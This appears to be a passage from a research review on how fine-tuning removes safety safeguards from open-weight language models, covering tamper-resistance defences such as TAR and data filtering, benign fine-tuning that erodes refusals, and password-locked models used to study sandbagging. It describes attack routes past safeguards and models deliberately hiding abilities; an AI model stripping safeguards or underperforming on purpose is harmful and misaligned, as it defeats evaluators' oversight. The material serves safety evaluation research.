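The researchers then ran up to 26 test attacks, most of them 500 steps long, and measured the model's knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover expert knowledge that is close to, but not the same as, what someone would need for a weapon or a cyberattack. Guessing scores 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier unlearning method. Its last column shows how many points TAR lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam, excluding subjects related to the restricted field.

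| Field | Original model | After TAR | After TAR and attacks | After RMU and attacks | General ability lost to TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% | 12.6 points |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 7.5 points |

By these figures, TAR resisted the attacks much better than RMU, whose effect they almost erased. But the figures are averages over all the attacks, and Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that resistance to LoRA-style fine-tuning and to some unfamiliar learning rates varied. TAR also reduced general ability substantially, by 10.6 points on average. It protected refusals much less. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts worked on the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary version.

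### How small changes in the test overturned the results

Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the published tests of TAR and Representation Noising in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Representation Noising is meant to turn a model's internal representations of harmful material into random noise. The team tested the defended models that the original researchers had released, using only the kinds of attack those researchers had claimed the models could withstand.

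The smallest change was to shuffle the training data. The original code for Representation Noising presented the examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the defended model about as harmful as one with no defence.

TAR had the same problem. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks from the original tests, where two had failed completely and the third had raised the model's biology score only to about 45%. They ran each attack five times, and the best run of each raised the score above 60%, close to the score of the original model. The published figures fell within the range of the new ones, so Tamirisa and colleagues had reported their runs correctly. But they had made too few, because an attacker can repeat the training and keep the best result.

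Attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the original researchers' training code with a widely used program, and more reliable still when they slightly changed the training schedule. They suspect TAR works partly by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable enough to wreck the model. If so, an attack that gets through those steps smoothly meets little further resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a similar early spike during development and thought their choice of $L_{\text{attack}}$ had dealt with it.

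Qi and colleagues got past the safeguard in an early version of the TAR model without any fine-tuning. The model scored about 25% on biology questions in the standard test format, but above 45% when they put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read the answers from its full replies. Its makers had meanwhile found a fault in their training data and released a second version without this weakness. But the second version often produced nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, down from 74.4% for the original Llama model. It had also become more willing to help with other kinds of harm, complying with 18.8% of one set of harmful requests, up from 4.3%.

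The headline average also obscured successful attacks. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined reported the mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. Only two used LoRA, and both succeeded. In a made-up example, 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two restore it to 65%. The mean is about 28%, which looks like a nearly perfect defence, even though any attacker who tries LoRA gets 65%.

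Tamirisa and colleagues have since scaled back their claim from resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, as Qi and colleagues quote it, to "hundreds of steps" in the current text of their paper.

### Thousands of examples, a few hundred steps

According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps at most. Defences that resist longer fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

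Part of this gap may arise because a paper reports examples while a tester reports steps. One step usually covers a batch of examples, so 300 steps with 32 examples each would use 9,600 examples. For TAR, though, the gap is real, because both figures are in steps. It was claimed to withstand 5,000 steps, and attacks broke it in 1,000.

TamperBench later gave several defences a second outside test. The public TAR model's worst-case score was 0.12 lower than that of undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

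Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models. Four changed the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on the two models for which the paper gives this comparison. Two others cut the Llama models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro to between 7% and 9%, which is worse than guessing, and the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. The seventh, TAR, lowered that score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

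These results show that the 10% cap doesn't count any ability the defence itself destroyed, because it compares the attacked model with the defended model. Even if a defence ruined the model, an attack on it would still pass. A fair report has to give both the ability lost to the defence and the ability lost to the attack.

The defences did work against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned a method called Booster for this purpose, the attack raised Qwen3-8B's harmfulness to 0.07 instead of 0.56. On Llama-3-8B the improvement was smaller, from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, no version of the two defences they tuned this way kept the score below 0.82. Such a defence might help a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers because, unlike a developer that publishes the weights, it can limit the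 number of steps and screen the data.

### Leaving the knowledge out

TamperBench tested only safeguards based on refusals. Another approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. Ordinary safety training seems to hide knowledge more than remove it, which would explain why a little fine-tuning brings it back. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach that material from scratch.

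For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, some with the full data and others with data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two technical terms from a list drawn from 24,453 scientific papers on relevant subjects. In the full version of the filter, a small language model then read the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones, which took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped this check and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training data, though much of that was probably harmless.

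The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on WMDP's biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues had to clean up those questions first, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the papers used to build the filter for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the filtered knowledge either, but it quickly undid the safeguards added later.

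The approach has several weaknesses, most of which O'Brien and colleagues report themselves:

- **The model can still read.** When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, prevented this. But none of the defences, alone or together, survived fine-tuning combined with a passage to read.
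- **It may not work for tendencies.** Filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, and not for general ways of behaving, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. If they are right, filtering can't do for honesty what it does for virology.
- **It depends on the filter.** Casper and colleagues cite the gpt-oss study as a case in which filtering was ineffective, and suggest that success may depend on the details of how a developer does it.
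- **The models were small and weak.** They had no training as assistants, and the researchers stopped once the unfiltered one reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions.

The first weakness matters less than it may appear, at least for facts that are easy to find. If a model needs a search engine to answer, its user could have found the same facts without the model.

### Is 10,000 steps a lot?

O'Brien and colleagues say plainly that surviving a short fine-tuning run isn't enough. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning has the skills and equipment to run thousands, at little extra cost. The cost of the whole attack shows the weakness better than the number of steps. The online essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* gives a rough estimate of $200, and a more careful estimate from 2026 is about $50.

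Data may be a larger obstacle for an attacker than computing. Building the WMDP questions and their accompanying datasets cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues guess that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to collect good material. By these estimates, the data costs hundreds of times as much as the computing. If so, filtering would protect a model mainly where dangerous knowledge is scarce.

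In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested data filtering in a case where the removed data is easy to get (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). Protein language models learn from protein sequences the way a chatbot learns from text. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and some leave viruses out of the training data as a precaution. The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, both with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, and left their performance on other proteins nearly unchanged.

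Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored what the filtered models had lost. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, it used less than half a percent of the compute used to pre-train the model. The $50 estimate for undoing Deep Ignorance comes from the same paper and assumes the attacker already has the data.

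In one encouraging result, the computing power needed for recovery rose faster than model size, so the largest models needed more data as well as more computing power per token. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), an earlier study of text models, found no such rise in the share of training data needed. We still don't know whether filtering becomes more or less durable in models hundreds of times larger, which is probably the most important open question for this approach.

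### A challenge and an improvement

A second paper from October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues), directly disputes the Deep Ignorance result. Its first author, Domenic Rosati, also led the work on Representation Noising. A neural network can have many equivalent sets of weights, which give identical answers but respond differently to further training. Rosati and colleagues asked whether the filtered model's resistance would survive a switch from one such set to another.

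Researchers fine-tuned the Deep Ignorance models on WMDP's biology questions for 293 steps. In their published form, the filtered model reached 58.5% on the questions it had trained on, and the unfiltered model reached 68.9%. The filtered model's disadvantage disappeared when it was rewritten in an equivalent form, which reached 69.3%. Rewriting the unfiltered model in another equivalent form made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, although nobody had removed any knowledge from it.

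Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance, which goes further than their evidence. They ran each attack three times, for a small fraction of the 10,000 steps in the original study, and used a simple training algorithm that is sensitive to this kind of rewriting of the weights. On questions the models had not trained on, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, so the gap shrank from about 15 points to 6. Their more general point is hard to dispute, though. If an easy change that leaves every answer the same can alter the number of steps an attack needs, then a step count measured on one version of the weights does not guarantee much.

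*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) tried to improve on filtering by combining it with active suppression, in which ordinary pre-training alternates with updates that steer the model away from unwanted knowledge. The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. With a model of 1 billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. This is a large gain, but the attack could still be cheap. If attacking a filtered model cost $50, a twentyfold increase would bring the cost to $1,000.

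Filters also make mistakes, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to tolerate them. During pre-training, the developer steers dangerous knowledge into one part of the network, then deletes that part before release. Earlier experiments suggest that this can work even if the developer identifies only half of the harmful material, because related knowledge tends to collect in the same place. The developer could also keep the complete model for trusted users.

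### What a durability claim has to state

Casper and colleagues accept that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Safes have a similar limit. Qi and colleagues point to the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open. A useful claim about a model's safeguard likewise needs at least four pieces of information to describe what the attacker had and how long the safeguard held.

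Testers who claim that a safeguard survives tampering should list the kinds of tampering they tried and give the worst result as well as the average. At least one attack should come from someone who has studied how the defence works and looked for its weak point, as Qi and colleagues did with TAR. The list should also include attacks other than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can often get past its safeguards with fewer resources by manipulating its prompts or internal activations.

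**The search effort.** A failed attack means little if the testers tried it once. Suppose that a randomly chosen run succeeds with probability $p$. The chance that $n$ independent runs all fail is $(1-p)^n$, so $n$ failures rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of $p$ above

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

With five runs, this limit is 45%. An attack that works 40% of the time could still fail in all five. With 40 runs, the limit falls to about 7%, a success rate that is still useful to an attacker who can make a few dozen attempts. TamperBench's search is guided, not random, so the formula fits it only roughly, but it shows why a handful of runs can't support a strong claim.

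Testers should report how much ability the model loses when the defence is added and how much it loses in the attack. They should measure the first loss on a wide range of tasks, including harmless questions in the restricted field. The TAR paper reported a drop of about 10 points on a general exam, but it was outsiders who found that the model could no longer do school mathematics.

Dollars are a better measure of the fine-tuning budget than steps alone, provided that researchers also report where the data came from. A step count leaves out the size of each batch and, if Rosati and colleagues are right, depends on how the developer happens to have written the weights. The source of the data matters because fifty dollars with a ready-made dataset is a much lower barrier than fifty dollars plus a year of an expert's time.

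An honest claim about a hypothetical model's safeguard might read: "We ran nine attacks 40 times each, using public data and spending up to $500 per run. No version that kept 90% of its general ability scored above 35% on our biology test. Adding the safeguard lowered general ability by 2 points. We did not test attackers with private data." Readers need the last sentence most, though a developer may not like publishing it.

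None of the defences discussed here could yet support a claim that strong against a serious attacker, but they may still be useful against a weaker threat. Most people who fine-tune a model don't want to remove its safeguards. Qi and colleagues argue that a defence that only prevents accidental removal would be progress, as long as its makers don't claim more.

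## What does ordinary, harmless fine-tuning do to a safety result?

Fine-tuning a model to summarise meetings or answer customers' questions often unintentionally weakens its refusals. The loss ranges from none to nearly total, and nobody can yet reliably predict it from the task.

To test whether ordinary fine-tuning changes a safety result, evaluators fine-tune a copy of the model as a customer would and repeat the refusal test. They should also check that the copy got better at the customer's task, because a customer wouldn't deploy a copy that hadn't improved.

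### The 2023 experiment

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first showed the problem in a leading commercial model. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat with the settings in its official training guide. They trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with answers, and also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. Each run lasted one epoch, or one pass through the data.

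The test had 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
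| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Harmless data did much less damage than harmful data. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, left GPT-3.5 Turbo with a harmfulness rate of 31.8%, while just ten openly harmful examples took it to 88.8%. Refusals on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. Adding 250 examples of safe behaviour to Alpaca cut the rate to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better.

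### From no loss to near-total loss

Later tests found a much wider range of effects. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion weights on up to five kinds of harmless data, for one epoch each. The average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests fell in 15 of 16 cases. The team works for Lexsi Labs, and the paper presents the team's own tool for measuring and repairing such damage.

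Fine-tuning on school mathematics lowered refusal rates by at most 5.6 percentage points, while fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset lowered them by 26 to 44. Programming data lowered Qwen3-4B's refusal rate by 0.3 points and Llama-3.2-3B's by 64.5, from 78.1% to 13.6%. A customer could not have predicted these drops from the model alone or the type of data alone.

General safety tests can also miss damage in the customer's own field. When Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, where the model already did badly, the share of answers that cited traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

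Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, complied with fewer harmful requests after they fine-tuned it on Alpaca and Dolly. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards to its fine-tuning service or to the finished model. The 2023 figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo may therefore be a poor guide to what OpenAI's customers get now.

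### When a broken model looks dangerous

Some of the measured damage to safety is not real. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should choose training settings as customers do, by accuracy on the new task. They fine-tuned four models on four tasks with checkable answers. In the most accurate versions, the share of harmful answers rose for 11 of the 16 pairs of model and task and fell for 5. For Qwen-3-4B, it fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after mathematics training.

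The two largest increases, from 27.0% to 48.7% and from 6.8% to 35.8%, came from training on a science quiz with one-letter answers. The trained models began to answer harmful requests with single letters, and the automatic judge marked many of those letters as unsafe, although a model that replies "C" to a request for bomb instructions is malfunctioning rather than dangerous. No other increase exceeded 8 percentage points.

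The choice of test questions can change whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. In a study by Seth and colleagues, a medical model refused 79.5% of the requests in one set and 22.1% in another. A model can also respond safely to a harmful request without refusing, by giving a warning or general information. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, so a fall in refusals can overstate the rise in harm.

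### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

One explanation is that refusal depends mostly on the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of harmful requests. If $x$ is a harmful request, $h_1$ the opening of a harmful answer and $h_2$ the rest, the chance of getting the whole answer is

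$$P(h_1,h_2\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\,P(h_2\mid x,h_1)$$

Safety training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. If the factors are 0.001 and 0.9, the harmful answer appears less than once in a thousand attempts. Raising the first factor to 0.2 makes it appear 18% of the time. Fine-tuning on customers' data could easily raise the first factor this much, because such data typically teaches a model to start helping straight away.

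The experiments support this account fairly well. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. When they made the base model, which has no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

They also fine-tuned the chat model while protecting its opening words. For each token in the desired answer, their method multiplies training's usual push towards a higher probability by

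$$w_t=2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the token's probabilities before fine-tuning and at the current training step, $\sigma$ is again an S-shaped curve, and $\beta_t$ sets how strictly the method protects position $t$. The value of $\beta_t$ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has made a token ten times as likely as it was before fine-tuning, the push drops to 2% of its normal strength at positions two to five, but only to 89% at later positions.

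Ordinary training on summaries of chat conversations raised the harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the protection, the rate reached only 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. The protection was less worthwhile on mathematics, where it lowered the harmfulness rate from 3.3% to 2.0% but also lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%.

The first-few-words account doesn't explain the result for Gemma-1.1-7B, though. That model also opened nearly all its refusals with the same few words, yet ordinary training on the chat summaries barely affected it (1.8% before, 2.0% after). This may be because the researchers trained Gemma with a quarter of the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

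Safety training can probably be made to extend further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training models in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama to switch to a refusal after a harmful opening, and this version lost less safety in later benign fine-tuning.

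Another explanation is that safety and the new task depend on some of the same weights, so learning the task overwrites the safety training. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, added random noise to a Llama model's weights and found that its refusals disappeared while its general usefulness declined only slowly. This suggests refusals are fragile, but it doesn't suggest they occupy a separate set of weights.

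SafeLoRA tests the idea more directly. It estimates which directions of change in the weights matter for safety by comparing a model's weights before and after its original safety training, then adjusts the customer's update to fit those directions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it made both of their Llama models safer but less accurate. On Qwen-3-8B trained on science questions, it reduced both safety and accuracy. If safety had a separate place in the weights, protecting it should not reduce accuracy so much. Seth and colleagues also cite evidence that changes that serve safety are hard to separate from those that serve ability.

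Some harmless examples change a model in much the same way as harmful ones. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers picked out such examples and showed that training on them weakened safety. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), the damage peaked at about 50 to 100 selected examples from Dolly. These examples are hard to spot by eye. Earlier research linked the damage to lists, bullet points and mathematical formats, but mathematics did the least damage in tests by Seth and colleagues.

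The third explanation is forgetting, in which a model loses old behaviour that the new training doesn't exercise. Kim and colleagues cut harmful answers from 16.0% to 4.8% by mixing safety examples into the Dolly dataset. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, which did far less damage than training on the original answers. This suggests that the damage depends on how much the model has to change to fit the data.

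This second experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Fraser and colleagues describe their open-weight models as instruction-tuned, but the paper links to the base versions, which have little refusal behavior for fine-tuning to remove. Part of the rise in harmful answers may have come from the models learning to answer questions at all.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports signs that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model without erasing it, so "forgetting" may also be the wrong word for this change.

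Each explanation suggests a remedy: protecting the opening words, restricting the update or rehearsing the old behaviour. All three have worked at least partly, so their success doesn't show which explanation is right.

### How much of the damage comes from poor settings?

Kim and colleagues argue that bad training choices cause much of the damage. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and varied the learning rate, batch size and length of training. The model gave harmful answers to 16.0% of harmful requests after their standard run and 4.6% after their best run, which also produced a higher score on a test of conversation. On Alpaca, the rate fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, with a slightly lower conversation score. Fine-tuning on a third dataset, ORCA, did almost no damage even without adjusting these settings.

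They then cut the rates to about 3% by keeping a running average of the weights during training:

$$\bar\theta_t=\eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

In this formula, $\theta_t$ is the set of weights after step $t$, $\bar\theta_t$ is the average, and $\eta$ is the share carried over from the previous average. The paper says the average preserves the original model's safety. But with $\eta$ = 0.25, the value that gave the best results, the original weights would make up less than 0.1% of the average after five steps. The method worked, but this explanation is probably incomplete.

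The results show that testers can badly overstate the danger by training carelessly. They don't show that good settings remove it:

- The best settings still left Qwen2.5-3B giving harmful answers to 13.3% of plain harmful requests and Phi-3 to 18.3%, down from 63.5% and 49.0%.
- Jailbreak prompts still worked on the Llama model 48.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% before the tuning.
- All three models became less willing to answer harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. For Llama, the share answered fell from 80.5% to 74.8%.
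- None of the models had more than 7 billion weights.

In practice, customers have to measure safety to find the safe settings, and most probably measure only how well the model does its new job. Following the official instructions isn't enough either, since the 16.1% that Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured for Llama came from the recommended settings.

Researchers still disagree about whether gentler training reduces performance. Experiments in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) achieved similar gains on new tasks with little or no forgetting, even in a model of 14 billion weights, but they measured general abilities, not safety. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), a fixed low learning rate badly hurt performance on the new task. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025)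 argues from theory that there are fundamental limits on how much safety and new ability a model can have together.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that training models to resist jailbreaks in several languages made them more vulnerable. No learning rate tested, over a twentyfold range, made the models safer overall, and the damage also appeared in models with 12 to 14 billion weights. But the training data was about jailbreaks, so the result may not apply to fine-tuning on a customer's summaries or invoices.

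Poor fine-tuning settings probably explain much, but not all, of the loss of safety in the best-known experiments. An evaluator should therefore test with the settings customers use, including some bad ones.

### Why this test needs a distribution

Evaluators who imitate an attacker look for the worst case, and TamperBench does this even for its attacks that use harmless data. A customer doesn't search for the worst case, so the effect on her model's safety depends on her dataset, her settings and chance.

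To find out what happens to ordinary customers, evaluators need a sample of ordinary modifications. The worst result across all harmless datasets wouldn't show this, because an attacker could deliberately assemble the 100 harmless examples that do the most damage.

They also need to repeat each one with several random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events in training, such as the order of the examples. If $X$ is the refusal rate after fine-tuning and $T$ is the customer's task, with its data and settings, the total variation splits into two parts:

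$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=\mathrm{Var}\big(E[X\mid T]\big)+E\big[\mathrm{Var}(X\mid T)\big]$$

The first part is the difference between tasks, and the second is chance variation between runs of the same task. An evaluator who runs each task once can't tell them apart.

Chance can affect the safety result considerably. Fraser and colleagues ran every combination of model and dataset with five seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B complied with between 73% and 82% of harmful requests after four epochs on Dolly, depending on the run. Some of that spread came from randomness in how a model generates text. When asked twice to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned model scolded the user the first time and wrote racist remarks the second.

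Seth and colleagues used only one seed, so their smallest changes, such as the 0.3-point fall, could be noise. But random variation of the size Fraser and colleagues found is too small to explain a fall of 64.5 points.

Choosing a fair sample of tasks is harder than adding seeds. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tested fine-tuned models published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. These are closer to real use than models fine-tuned in a laboratory. However, the researchers chose them partly for variety, included some whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals, and warn that the sample is not random. Companies that sell fine-tuning could choose a fairer sample, because they can see which tasks their customers train for and how often.

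### Ten copies of one model

The numbers in this example are invented. A released model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests. An evaluator makes ten copies, fine-tunes each on a different task chosen at random from customers' tasks, and repeats the test. The copies refuse 97, 96, 96, 95, 95, 94, 93, 92, 90 and 42 requests.

| Figure | Value | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 89% | Across many customers, fine-tuning costs about 9 points of refusal on average |
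| Standard deviation | about 17 points | The mean is a poor guide to any one customer's copy |
| Share of copies below 80% | 1 in 10 | Serious failures happen in ordinary use, at a rate this sample can't pin down |
| Worst case | 42% | At least one ordinary task can remove most of the refusals |

A developer who reported only the mean of 89% would be accurate, but no copy scored 89%. Nine did better and one did far worse. The worst case shows that a bad outcome is possible, but an attacker could produce a worse one, and most customers wouldn't get a result that bad.

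For a regulator or an insurer, the share of bad copies may be the most useful figure. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) argues similarly for training methods that limit how often safety gets worse, instead of the average loss. But ten copies are too few to estimate that share well. With one failure in ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 45%. Even if none had failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

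The evaluator should then fine-tune four more copies on the bad copy's task, each with a new seed. If the new copies refuse 40, 45, 43 and 41 requests, the cause is probably the task or its settings, and the developer can warn customers about it. If they refuse 93, 95, 92 and 94, the first run was probably unlucky. A warning about that task would help very little, and customers would need to test the exact copy they plan to deploy.

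## Can fine-tuning reveal an ability that a model hides?

Fine-tuning can usually reveal a hidden ability, at least when researchers hid it themselves and have correct examples to train on. In such experiments, a handful of examples, and sometimes only one, restored most of the hidden ability. However, fine-tuning can also teach a model the ability being tested instead of revealing one it already had, and a model whose score doesn't rise may still have the ability.

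### What counts as a hidden ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it answers well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, provided the prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it couldn't include a French-English dictionary. An ability that a model possesses but doesn't exhibit is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out.

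Prompting alone can't prove that a model lacks an ability. An evaluator can instead train the model to do the task well and see how easily it improves.

An ability can stay hidden without anyone intending it. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. A developer can also hide an ability by mistake, through unlearning that suppresses knowledge without removing it, or on purpose, much as Volkswagen concealed its cars' emissions from regulators. Safety researchers worry most about sandbagging, where the model itself hides the ability.

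### Models that need a password

Researchers know of few natural examples, and an evaluator who finds nothing in a real model can't tell whether there was anything to find. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models whose hidden abilities they could check, called password-locked models. They trained each one on two kinds of examples:

$$\{(x,\;y_{\text{weak}})\}\;\cup\;\{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\;y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

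Here $x$ is a prompt and pwd is the password. The desired answer $y_{\text{weak}}$ comes from a much weaker model when there is no password, and the desired answer $y_{\text{strong}}$ comes from a strong model when the password is on either side of the prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the correct answers. The finished model performs like the weak model unless the prompt includes the password. The researchers then fine-tuned it without the password and compared its new score with its score when given the password.

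Researchers trained models of about 7 billion weights to hide their ability on four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a page of working and is easier to memorise.

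Training in one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. However, the locks were weaker in that version, and the results on MMLU varied by subject. Training on a subject that the researchers had never locked had a much smaller effect.

Better demonstrations helped more than extra ones. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, outperformed Llama-7B but often scored far below what they reached with the password, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem is worst for the world's most capable model, because no better model exists to supply the demonstrations.

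The researchers had added these locks by fine-tuning, which may make them shallow. To check, they trained tiny models of 18 million weights to apply chains of simple functions to short strings of digits, and locked some of them from the start of training. Fine-tuning still unlocked these models, but it took two to four times as much data. The experiment doesn't show how much harder it would be to remove a lock from pre-training in a large model.

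### When nobody can write a good example

When evaluators can recognise a good answer but can't produce one, they can use reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several versions of this. In one, the locked model answered 640 problems, and the researchers trained it on 64 of the best answers and repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the lost performance on writing and criticising code.

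Reinforcement learning worked much less well on mathematics, where the weak model that the locked model imitated was very bad. It can only reward good answers that the model happens to give. The 50 rounds produced 32,000 answers. If a locked model answered correctly once in a million attempts (a made-up rate), there would be a 97% chance that none of the 32,000 was correct, and training would have nothing to reinforce.

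The problem is harder when evaluators can't reliably judge the answers either. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, presented at a 2026 conference, studied models trained to sandbag on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, and found that combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning could reliably restore performance even when the supervision was weak. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* notes that the tasks were short and took a single step, while long projects would give a model many more chances for quiet sabotage. It adds that the result depends on the model being unable to distinguish training from real use.

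### Two teams and five models

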